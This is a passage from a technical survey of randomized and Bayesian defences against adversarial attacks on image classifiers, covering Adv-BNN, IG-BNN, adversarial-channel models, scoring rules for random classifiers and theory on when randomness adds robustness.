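The result is the posterior distribution over the network's weights. From here on, $w$ is the set of weights that the network uses in one run, and the trained parameters have their own symbols. To classify a new image, a Bayesian neural network (BNN) averages the predictions from every possible $w$, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. In practice, it averages the predictions from $m$ draws of $w$.

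The difficulty is $p(D)$, an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Sampling methods avoid computing it, but the most accurate of them, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, is very slow. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Adv-BNN uses variational inference instead, which picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member $q(w)$ closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

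$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w)\big],$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Putting Bayes' rule into this definition and rearranging gives

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big).$$

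Because the left side does not depend on $q$, any change to $q$ that raises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the last term by the same amount, which brings $q$ closer to the posterior. The bound contains no intractable terms. Its first term is high when the sampled weights predict the labels well, and its second term penalizes moving $q$ away from the prior.

Liu and colleagues gave every weight its own normal distribution, independent of all the others:

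$$q(w) = \prod_j \mathcal N(w_j;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2), \qquad \sigma_j = \exp(s_j).$$

Training adjusts $\mu_j$ and $s_j$, and the exponential keeps the standard deviation positive. The prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma_0$ for every weight. With these choices the KL term has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big) = \sum_j \left[\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_j} + \frac{\sigma_j^2 + \mu_j^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12\right].$$

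Independence between weights is a poor assumption for convolutional networks, because the weights within a kernel seem to be highly correlated. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this but chose the factorised form because it is simple and fast.

### The Adv-BNN objective

Adv-BNN changes the first term of the ELBO. It evaluates the likelihood of each label at the worst input within the perturbation radius instead of at the clean image:

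$$\max_{\mu, s} \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i + \delta_i, w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big).$$

The minimum is outside the expectation, so the attacker has to choose one perturbation for each image that works against the whole distribution of weights. The worst input is at least as bad as the clean one, so the new objective is never larger than the ELBO and is therefore still a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, though a looser one.

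For training, Liu and colleagues divided by $N$, changed the sign and added a factor that can weaken the KL term. Their symbol for it is $\alpha$, which already stands for PNI's noise coefficient, so call it $\beta$. With $L$ as the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x, w)$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i + \delta_i; w), y_i\big) + \frac{\beta}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

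The factor $\beta$ is included because the KL term grows with the number of weights and can dominate the loss when there are few images. In a network with a million weights and 5,000 training images, a divergence of only 0.01 per weight adds 2 to the loss, while guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3. Liu and colleagues kept the full KL term ($\beta = 1$) on CIFAR-10 and used $\beta = 1/50$ on STL-10 and ImageNet-143. Reducing $\beta$ to 1/50 has the same effect as counting every training image 50 times, so the 5,000 training images of STL-10 count as 250,000. This makes the weight distribution narrower than the data justify, even before accounting for the attack.

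### One training step

Each update goes through four steps.

1. Run PGD on a batch of images. Liu and colleagues used ten steps, with a radius of 8/256 for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet-143. The network draws new weights at every step, so this is a single-draw attack.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed, draw $z \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$, and set $w = \mu + \exp(s) \odot z$.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the attacked images with these weights, and add the KL term from its formula.
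4. Backpropagate and update $\mu$ and $s$.

Writing the weights as $\mu + \exp(s) \odot z$ puts all the randomness into $z$, which has no trainable parameters, so ordinary backpropagation works. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the sampled weight $w_j$, the gradients for its two parameters are

$$\mu_j:\;\; g_j + \frac{\beta}{N}\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_0^2}, \qquad\quad s_j:\;\; g_j\,\sigma_j z_j + \frac{\beta}{N}\left(\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1\right).$$

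The first part of the gradient for $s_j$ has the same form as PNI's gradient for $\alpha$, except that each weight has its own $s_j$. The second part, which PNI lacks, prevents the collapse that affects PNI. As $\sigma_j$ shrinks, the first part also shrinks, but the second approaches $-\beta/N$, so gradient descent increases the noise again. The KL term therefore serves the same purpose as the explicit noise reward in Learn2Perturb.

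The second-order expansion used earlier to explain PNI's collapse also shows where the noise settles. Let $h_j$ be the second derivative of the average attacked loss with respect to weight $j$. Setting the expected gradient for $s_j$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \frac{N h_j}{\beta} + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}.$$

The noise on a weight stays close to $\sigma_0$ if the weight barely affects the loss, and is much smaller if it affects the loss strongly. With the CIFAR-10 settings ($N = 50{,}000$, $\beta = 1$, $\sigma_0 = 0.05$), the standard deviation is 0.05 for a weight with $h_j = 0$ and about 0.0045 for one with $h_j = 1$. Distributing noise this way is sensible for expressing uncertainty about the weights, but it has no direct connection with robustness because the update, like PNI's, doesn't account for how the noise would change the next attack.

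Liu and colleagues printed PyTorch code for the layer, which adds the gradients of the KL term by hand during backpropagation. The variable named "sigma" holds $s$. The code has no $\beta$, but passing $N/\beta$ in place of $N$ supplies it. The linear-layer example omits two arguments the function needs.

Adv-BNN stores a mean and a noise level for every weight, so it has twice as many parameters as the original network, whereas PNI adds only a few. Training takes little longer than ordinary adversarial training with the same ten-step attack, since both need eleven gradient calculations per update. Prediction takes more computation because each random draw of the weights requires a full run of the network. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-143 levelled off at 10 to 20 draws.

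### Reported gains

Liu and colleagues compared Adv-BNN with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet-143. STL-10 images are 96×96 pixels, larger than those in CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-143 is a 143-class subset of ImageNet with 64×64 images. They used a VGG network for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143 and a smaller network for STL-10. The test attack was 20-step PGD, with new weights sampled at every step.

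| Dataset | Method | Clean | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.035 | ε = 0.055 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 68.7% | 45.4% | 26.9% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 | Adversarial training | 63.2% | 46.7% | 27.4% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| | Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 51.8% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 21.1% |

| Dataset | Method | Clean | ε = 0.004 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.02 |
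|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-143 | Adversarial training | 48.7% | 37.6% | 23.0% | 12.4% | 7.5% |
| | Adv-BNN | 47.3% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 30.2% | 24.6% |

At a radius of 0.035 (about 9/255), slightly larger than the one used in training, Adv-BNN gained 14.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on STL-10. On ImageNet-143 it gained 16.3 points at the training radius of 0.01. It lost between 0.6 and 3.3 points on clean images. Liu and colleagues suggested a smaller $\beta$ for users who want to recover that accuracy, though by the formula above this would also reduce the noise. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 hardly changed the results, which they took as evidence that extra effort would gain an attacker little, but each step still used a single draw of the weights.

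In the Adv-BNN paper, a Bayesian neural network (BNN) trained on clean images was no more robust than an ordinary network. The paper also reports how well attacks transfer between models, measured as the accuracy a network loses to images made against another model divided by the accuracy it loses to images made against itself. Between the ordinary network and the clean-trained BNN, this fraction was about 0.85 in both directions, so the two had largely the same weaknesses. Among random self-ensemble, adversarial training and Adv-BNN, it was 0.5 to 0.6.

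Later work with better inference methods also found that Bayesian weights alone give no protection. Feng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a factorised Gaussian posterior on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with 40-step PGD at 8/255, using ten weight draws per step. Its accuracy fell from 94.75% to 5.25%, compared with 4.74% for the ordinary network under attack. A small network trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST handwritten digits had 0.57% accuracy at a radius of 0.3, compared with 1.10% without Bayesian weights. Several earlier papers had claimed that BNNs are inherently robust, and Feng and colleagues traced those results to faults in the evaluation code.

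If the noise does nothing alone, the 14-point gain must come from combining it with adversarial training. The combination may produce better weights, or noise may hinder an attack only when adversarial examples are scarce. An undefended network has so many adversarial examples that even a rough gradient leads to one, but an attacker facing an adversarially trained network needs a more accurate gradient, which a single draw may not provide.

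### Why the combination might help

Liu and colleagues explained the gain by the rate at which the loss changes near an image, known as the local Lipschitz constant. For a small perturbation,

$$L\big(f(x+\delta; w), y\big) \approx L\big(f(x; w), y\big) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L\big(f(x; w), y\big).$$

To first order, the worst $\delta$ within the radius moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ along the sign of its gradient, which adds $\varepsilon \,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ to the loss. Adversarial training therefore minimises the clean loss plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient, but only at the training images. Two members of the same group had earlier found that on CIFAR-10 the local Lipschitz constant stays very large at test images even when training has made it small at training images. Liu and colleagues hoped that weight noise would extend the effect of adversarial training to new images,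 based on an argument made for random self-ensemble that noise limits the sensitivity of the loss.

The argument gives a reason to try the combination but only weakly explains the result. It assumes a convex loss to get from noise to low sensitivity, as noted for random self-ensemble. If weight noise limited sensitivity, it should also have given the clean-trained BNN at least some protection. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the gradients at test images became smaller.

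### Posterior collapse and the information-gain method

The posterior of a neural network usually has many peaks, or modes, each corresponding to a different way of fitting the data. A factorised Gaussian has only one, so at best it covers the area around a single mode. In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) argued that this mode collapse limits Adv-BNN. Its weight draws all lie close together and are likely to share the same weaknesses, so averaging them does little to stop an attack. Doan and colleagues wanted draws from different modes, which might fail on different perturbations.

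Their method, IG-BNN, replaces the Gaussian with $n$ complete sets of weights, called particles, and trains them together by Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD). *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) describes SVGD as a combination of sampling and variational inference that moves particles towards the posterior while keeping them diverse. With a learning rate $r$, particle $i$ follows the update

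$$w^{(i)} \leftarrow w^{(i)} - r \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k\big(w^{(j)}, w^{(i)}\big)\,\nabla_{w^{(j)}} L_{\text{IG}} - \frac{\gamma}{n}\,\nabla_{w^{(j)}} k\big(w^{(j)}, w^{(i)}\big)\Big],$$

where $k(w, w') = \exp(-\|w - w'\|^2 / 2b^2)$ measures how similar two particles are and $b$ is the median distance between them. The first term moves each particle down a shared gradient, to which nearby particles contribute most. The second pushes particles apart, with a strength set by $\gamma$.

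The loss $L_{\text{IG}}$ contains the other new idea. The information gain of an image is

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = H\big[\mathbb{E}_w\, p(y \mid x, w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. The difference is large when the particles are individually confident but disagree. If one is certain of "cat" and another of "dog", the average prediction is split evenly and the gain is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If both give even odds, or both are certain of "cat", it is zero. Doan and colleagues conjectured that a robust network should gain the same information from an attacked image as from the clean one, and so they minimised

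$$L_{\text{IG}} = \mathbb{E}_w\big[L(f(x_{\text{adv}}; w), y)\big] + \lambda\,\big|\mathrm{IG}(x) - \mathrm{IG}(x_{\text{adv}})\big|.$$

The information-gain term cannot prevent collapse by itself. Doan and colleagues pointed out that if all the particles merge into one, the gain is zero for every image and the penalty disappears. The repulsion therefore has to keep the particles apart for the penalty to have any effect. Even SVGD may not do this, since *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2021) reports that SVGD particles tend to gather in a few modes near their starting points.

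Doan and colleagues tested with PGD, averaging the gradients over the weights, and used the same architectures as Adv-BNN. Their scores for adversarial training are the same as in the earlier table, so the table below covers only the Bayesian methods. "SVGD only" means particles without the information-gain term.

| Radius | CIFAR-10: Adv-BNN | CIFAR-10: IG-BNN | STL-10: Adv-BNN | STL-10: SVGD only | STL-10: IG-BNN |
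|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.7% | 83.6% | 59.9% | 63.6% | 64.3% |
| ε = 0.015 | 64.2% | 75.5% | 47.9% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| ε = 0.035 | 37.7% | 50.2% | 31.4% | 36.6% | 48.2% |
| ε = 0.055 | 16.3% | 26.8% | 16.7% | 24.3% | 34.9% |
| ε = 0.07 | 8.1% | 16.9% | 9.1% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

Adv-BNN scores lower here than in its own paper because the attack uses averaged gradients, an effect Roland Zimmermann found in 2019. IG-BNN beat Adv-BNN by 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.035 and by 16.8 points on STL-10. On STL-10, switching from the Gaussian to particles accounted for 5.2 of those points and the information-gain term for the other 11.6. IG-BNN also kept 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the gradient-free Square attack, much higher than under PGD, so it doesn't show the warning sign that WCA did.

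The baselines are less convincing. The scores for adversarial training match those in the Adv-BNN paper to the last digit, so Doan and colleagues probably copied them instead of training new networks. IG-BNN also averages the outputs of $n$ separate networks. If it uses all $n$ for every prediction, it is deterministic at test time, and the matched baseline would be an ensemble of $n$ adversarially trained networks, which the comparison lacks.

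Another experiment suggests that most of the robustness comes from the ensemble. Attacks on a single particle at a radius of 0.015 reduced that particle's accuracy to 0%, while the other particles still classified most of the images correctly. If this result is right, each particle is far less robust than an ordinary adversarially trained network, which scores 58.3% on CIFAR-10 at that radius. The defence would then depend on how hard it is to find one perturbation that fools enough particles at once.

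The paper's title refers to a theorem. Write $R$ for the error rate on clean images and $R_{\text{adv}}$ for the error rate on attacked ones. The theorem states that for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$|R_{\text{adv}} - R| \le 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_w[r_w] - \lambda\,|\mathrm{IG}(x) - \mathrm{IG}(x_{\text{adv}})|\big)\Big],$$

where $r_w = \sum_c p(c \mid x, w) \log p(c \mid x_{\text{adv}}, w)$ is higher when the clean and attacked predictions agree. Doan and colleagues read this as a reason to minimise the difference in information gain. But that difference only ever makes the bound looser, and the bound is tightest at $\lambda = 0$, where the term vanishes. The theorem therefore supports making the two predictions agree and gives no separate support to the information-gain term. It also bounds only the gap between two error rates, for the attacked images that a particular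 attack has produced. The case for the term is the 11.6 points on STL-10.

### Whether the result is still Bayesian

Feng and colleagues objected that neither Adv-BNN nor IG-BNN approximates a posterior. In variational inference, $\log p(D)$ is the sum of the ELBO and the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior $p(w \mid D)$. Because $\log p(D)$ is constant, raising the ELBO must bring $q$ closer to the posterior. Adv-BNN and IG-BNN both replace the images in $D$ with attacked versions generated during training, and IG-BNN also adds a penalty. The attacked images depend on the current $q$ and change after every update, so there is no fixed dataset, and therefore no constant sum and no particular posterior for $q$ to approach. The objective is still a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, but the gap between them is no longer the distance to the posterior, so raising the objective need not bring $q$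 closer to it.

The objection doesn't directly concern robust accuracy, since ordinary adversarial training works without approximating a posterior. But it matters to anyone who wants a BNN's uncertainty estimates, because the spread of $q$ no longer measures how much uncertainty the data leave. Feng and colleagues noted that the work on adversarially trained BNNs had tested only accuracy. An attacker may also care about the uncertainty. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) designed attacks that push a model's entire predictive distribution towards one the attacker chooses. Feng and colleagues also doubted that the Bayesian part of Adv-BNN adds any robustness beyond what adversarial training provides.

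Ye and Zhu had tried a more thoroughly Bayesian approach in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018). They treated the attacked dataset $\tilde D$ as random too, and alternated between two draws, one for the learner and one for the attacker:

$$p(w \mid \tilde D) \propto e^{-L(\tilde D; w)}\,p(w), \qquad p(\tilde D \mid w, D) \propto e^{\,L(\tilde D; w) - \kappa\, c(\tilde D, D)}.$$

Here $L(\tilde D; w)$ is the total loss, $c$ is the penalty for changing the data, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of that penalty. Drawing each variable in turn given the other is called Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution.

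This works only if the two formulas come from the same joint distribution, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) proved that they don't. By the learner's formula, the joint distribution must be $e^{-L(\tilde D; w)}\,p(w)\,G(\tilde D, D)$ for some function $G$ that does not involve $w$. The attacker's formula then requires $G \propto e^{\,2L(\tilde D; w) - \kappa\, c(\tilde D, D)}$, which does involve $w$, a contradiction. The formulas conflict because the learner makes high-loss combinations of weights and data less likely while the attacker makes them more likely. The alternating draws may still settle into some distribution over weights, but it is not the posterior of any model.

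A conference reviewer had raised the same point in 2018, asking what distribution the sampler was meant to reach. One reviewer called the results on pictures of clothing and traffic signs slightly better than the baselines, and another noted that they were slightly worse at small radii. Arce and colleagues criticized only the theory and took no position on whether the algorithm is useful.

### Modelling the attacker as a probabilistic channel

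Arce and colleagues responded to the problem by leaving the data alone and changing the model. They assume that an attacker turns each clean image $x$ into an attacked image $x'$ at random, according to a distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$ that they call the adversarial channel. The label then depends on $x'$, which the learner never observes. Averaging over everything the attacker might have done gives the probability of a label, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

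$$p(y \mid x, w) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x, w)}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big], \qquad p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{x_i'}\big[p(y_i \mid x_i', w)\big].$$

Since $D$ still contains the original images, this is the posterior of a fully specified model, and the usual ELBO applies. The ELBO contains the logarithm of an average over attacks, which is awkward to estimate, so Arce and colleagues used Jensen's inequality to replace it with a slightly lower bound:

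$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{x_i'}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i', w)\big]\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big).$$

Each training step samples a set of weights, samples an attack on each image from the channel, and follows the gradient. The method reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the channel always returns the worst-case input and the single best set of weights under a flat prior replaces the distribution over weights.

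Adv-BNN differs in two respects from the framework's intermediate case, which also combines a distribution over weights with a worst-case attacker. First, Adv-BNN uses one perturbation against the whole distribution $q$, whereas the framework's channel depends on the particular weights drawn and so represents a stronger attacker, who knows those weights. Second, the channel may depend on $x$ and $w$ but not on the label $y$, while PGD normally attacks the true label. If the attack depends on $y$, the model gives each label the probability it would have under an attack against that label, and these probabilities need not sum to one.

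In principle, Arce and colleagues' framework resolves the objection raised by Feng and colleagues, but only for channels that ignore the true label. One of Arce and colleagues' own channels doesn't meet this condition, because it is a neural network that takes the label as an input. Attacking the network's own prediction, as PNI does in training, would remove the problem.

The main experiments used a small convolutional BNN on MNIST. The attacker could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2, whereas the limit used elsewhere is a per-pixel radius. The test attack was 50-step PGD.

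| Defence | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attack | 87% | 14% |
| Channel: one-step attack plus Gaussian noise | 96% | 67% |
| Channel: mixture of one-step attacks and plain noise | 97% | 70% |
| Channel: attacks from a trained network | 96% | 60% |

Except for the mixture, the defended networks in the table were trained on equal parts clean and attacked images. Adding Gaussian noise to the one-step attack raised robust accuracy from 14% to 67%, which Arce and colleagues credited to modelling the attacker's uncertainty. But the baseline is weak, since training on one-step attacks is known to fail against PGD. The noise could also help simply by making the training attacks more varied. A comparison with multi-step PGD training, which Adv-BNN builds on, would be more informative.

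The predicted probabilities improved as well. Under PGD, the average negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 2.88 for the mixture channel and 14.90 for adversarial training. The approach also worked for predicting numbers. On a dataset of wine-quality ratings, PGD raised the typical error from 0.75 to 15.19 for an undefended BNN, but only from 0.79 to 0.90 for a BNN trained against the learned attacker.

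The same framework allows a defence at test time. The model treats an incoming image as possibly attacked and compares it with training images to infer what the original might have been. This defence reached 81% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, more than any of the trained defences, and 89% on clean images. It took 2.47 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for an ordinary BNN.

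## Scoring a random classifier, and what randomness can add in principle

A network with internal noise can classify the same input correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Its robust accuracy therefore depends on how many noise draws go into each answer and how many tries the attacker gets, and the same trained network can look strong or weak depending on this scoring rule. The theorems about randomness also assume particular rules, and some hold only for a network that draws its noise once per query.

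### Three scoring rules

Let $q$ be the share of noise draws on which the network mislabels a given attacked image.

- With one draw per query, the image scores $1-q$, the probability of a correct answer. Robust accuracy is the average of these scores over the test set.
- With averaging, the network runs on $m$ draws, averages the predicted probabilities and returns the most likely class.
- With repeated attempts, the attacker submits the same image $k$ times and wins if any answer is wrong. If each answer uses one fresh draw, the network survives with probability $(1-q)^k$.

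*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the danger from repeated attempts the Nag Factor. It matters when an attacker can easily make many queries and needs only one success, such as getting a banned image past a filter. If the error rate is 10% per draw, the chance of at least one error in ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The table shows the chance of failure for three error rates. It assumes two classes and uses a majority vote, which behaves much like averaging.

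| Error rate per draw | Vote of 11 draws | Ten attempts, one draw each | Ten attempts, 11-draw votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 65.1% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 24.7% | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| 60% | 75.3% | 99.99% | >99.99% |

Voting pushes an image's error rate towards 0% if it starts below 50% and towards 100% if it starts above. It therefore almost removes a 10% error rate but makes a 60% error rate worse.

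An average over the test set hides these differences. If every image has an error rate of 10%, ten attempts break about 65% of them. If one image in ten is always misclassified and the rest never are, the average is still 10%, but repeating the query gains the attacker nothing. An evaluator therefore needs the error rate of each image to score repeated attempts.

Adv-BNN averages its predictions over random draws. On ImageNet-143, Liu and colleagues needed 10 to 20 draws for both clean images and images attacked at radii of 0.01 and 0.02. Even with averaging, the predicted class of an image near a class boundary can change from run to run.

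Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a majority vote over many noisy copies. They ran the underlying classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. They also tested a deterministic version that used the same noise for every query. As the number of attempts grew, the random version began to perform worse than the deterministic one at every vote size, including the usual 100 copies.

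### What the attacker knows

As before, a white-box attacker knows the noise distribution but not the draw. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, 2023) also allowed the attacker unlimited queries and full access to gradients, but no influence over the draw. Dbouk and Shanbhag (*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, 2022) stated that the draw must be independent of the input, since otherwise the attacker could steer it by changing the image.

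The attacker therefore has to commit to a perturbation before the network draws its noise. Write $e(\delta, z)$ for 1 if the network is wrong on $x+\delta$ under draw $z$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_\delta \mathbb{E}_z\big[e(\delta, z)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_\delta e(\delta, z)\Big].$$

The left side is the highest error rate an attacker can cause knowing only the distribution, and the right side is the highest error rate an attacker can cause knowing the draw in advance. The difference is the most protection that keeping the draw secret can give. A system that resets its random seed before each query loses this protection if the attacker learns the seed.

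A huge number of possible draws doesn't guarantee a large difference. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that an attacker can often find a perturbation that works on a moderate number of draws and also on new ones.

### Averaging removes most of the randomness

As $m$ grows, the averaged network approaches the function

$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x; w, z)\big],$$

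which has no randomness and has an ordinary gradient. The standard deviation of each averaged class probability is at most $1/(2\sqrt m)$, which is 0.11 for 20 draws and 0.05 for 100. An adversarial example that fools $\bar f$ by a clear margin will therefore fool the averaged network on nearly every run. The attacker can estimate the gradient by averaging too, so the defence becomes almost a deterministic classifier that is expensive to run. Averaging stops an attacker from winning by repetition, but it also gives up most of the benefit of a secret draw.

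*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) contains a theorem for converting a random classifier into a deterministic one. The defender samples a set of draws once, keeps it for every query and takes a majority vote. With high probability, the resulting classifier has an adversarial loss close to that of the random one, and the number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the attacker's set of options.

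Fixing the noise worked well in two of the three defences that Lucas and colleagues tested with PGD on CIFAR-10. For randomized smoothing, the random and fixed versions had the same robust accuracy with about five or more noisy copies. For a defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, the two versions were nearly identical.

The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. It scored 88% with fresh noise, 67% with a single fixed pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of its robustness comes from the deterministic cleaning step. But the 21-point drop from fresh to fixed noise is large. Fresh noise may protect DiffPure, or the attack may have worked poorly against noise that changed at every step.

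Averaging can also reduce robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that picking one classifier at random from a set is never less robust than always using the worst member. They also constructed two linear classifiers whose average is less robust than either. An evaluator therefore can't infer the robustness of an averaged network from that of single draws.

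### A guarantee from the size of the noise

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, derived a bound on how much accuracy any attack can remove. Suppose a network adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input or to the activations of one layer. Let $\Delta$ be the largest Euclidean distance by which an allowed perturbation can move the values that receive the noise. The distributions of noisy values for the clean and attacked images then differ by a KL divergence of at most

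$$d = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Later layers cannot increase this divergence, because processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Only the layers before the noise matter, however sensitive the rest of the network is. If $H(x)$ is the entropy of the labels that the network gives to $x$ over many draws, the accuracy lost to the best possible attack is at most

$$1 - e^{-d}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{-H(x)}\big].$$

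The bound applies to one draw per query and to every attack within the radius, including those that average gradients. It needs noise that is large compared with $\Delta$, but large noise also makes the labels more random, which raises $H$ and weakens the bound. Like the theorem behind WCA, the bound limits only the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, and both fall to chance with enough noise.

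At the usual radius of 8/255, the bound allows an attack to remove practically all accuracy. The strongest Gaussian noise that Pinot and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so $d$ is about 24 and $e^{-d}$ is about $3\times10^{-11}$. The bound limits the loss to 50 points only if the radius is below about 1.4/255, even for a network that gives the same label on every draw.

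The measured results looked much better than the guarantee. Under 20-step PGD with gradients averaged over 80 draws, the noisy network kept 58.7% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for adversarial training. But an undefended network kept 38.4% under this PGD test, and a strong attack normally reduces such networks to about 0%, so the attack was evidently weak. Pinot and colleagues expected averaging over many more draws to lower their scores.

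The theorem covers noise on inputs or activations, so it does not directly apply to the weight noise in PNI's main results or in Adv-BNN. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) extends the approach to a more general class of random classifiers.

### When a random mixture can beat its members

Another line of theory concerns whether a random choice between classifiers can be more robust than any one of them. One example is a network with two inputs and output $x_1 + z x_2$, where $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and a positive output means the correct class. At the point $(0.3, 0)$, an attacker with a radius of 0.2 can lower $x_1$ to 0.1. Setting $x_2$ to $-0.2$ then fools the network with $z=+1$, and setting it to $+0.2$ fools the network with $z=-1$, but no single perturbation within that radius fools both.

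Each fixed network therefore fails, but a network that draws $z$ after the attack classifies the input correctly half the time. Over ten attempts, it fails at least once with probability 99.9%. Averaging the outputs over many draws gives almost exactly $x_1$, which stays positive, so the averaged network withstands the attack.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues named this situation after the game of matching pennies, in which a player loses by being predictable. Let $\pi(x,y)$ be the share of draws that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest share that one perturbation can fool together. If $R$ is the error rate under the best attack and $f_z$ is the network for draw $z$, they proved that

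$$R(\text{random network}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[R(f_z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big].$$

In the example, $\pi$ is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. A random network beats the best of its members only if the average of $\pi$ exceeds the gap between the members' average error and the best member's error. The draws must therefore be nearly as robust as the best single network and fail on different perturbations. Adv-BNN's draws are probably too similar for this, and IG-BNN's particles are individually too weak.

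Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that, for any random classifier with two classes, some deterministic threshold rule is at least as robust as the random classifier scored on one draw per query. The rule answers "class 1" whenever the probability of that label over the noise exceeds a suitable threshold $\alpha$. The theorem holds for noise on weights as well as inputs. With two classes, a defender who can compute enough draws to estimate this probability therefore has no need for a random answer.

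This seems to conflict with Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, who showed that a random classifier can outperform any deterministic one. But that result assumes a regularised adversary, whose objective includes a penalty, as Gnecco Heredia and colleagues pointed out. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that the contest between attacker and classifier always has approximate equilibria if both may randomise, but this doesn't rule out a deterministic classifier that does equally well.

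Both papers also proposed ways to train such mixtures. The 2020 paper reported 55% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues later called these training methods inadequate, citing 2022 work by Dbouk and Shanbhag. Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote in 2023 that existing random ensembles were more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed.

With more than two classes, randomness can help even when the defender may choose any function. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely points, each from a different class, arranged in a ring. An attacker can move any two neighbours to a common point, where a deterministic classifier has to choose one of their labels. Such a classifier can protect at most two of the five points,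 so its error rate is at least 3/5. A classifier that chooses between the two labels at random has an error rate of 1/2 on every point. In other constructions with many classes, the advantage of randomness approaches 50 percentage points.

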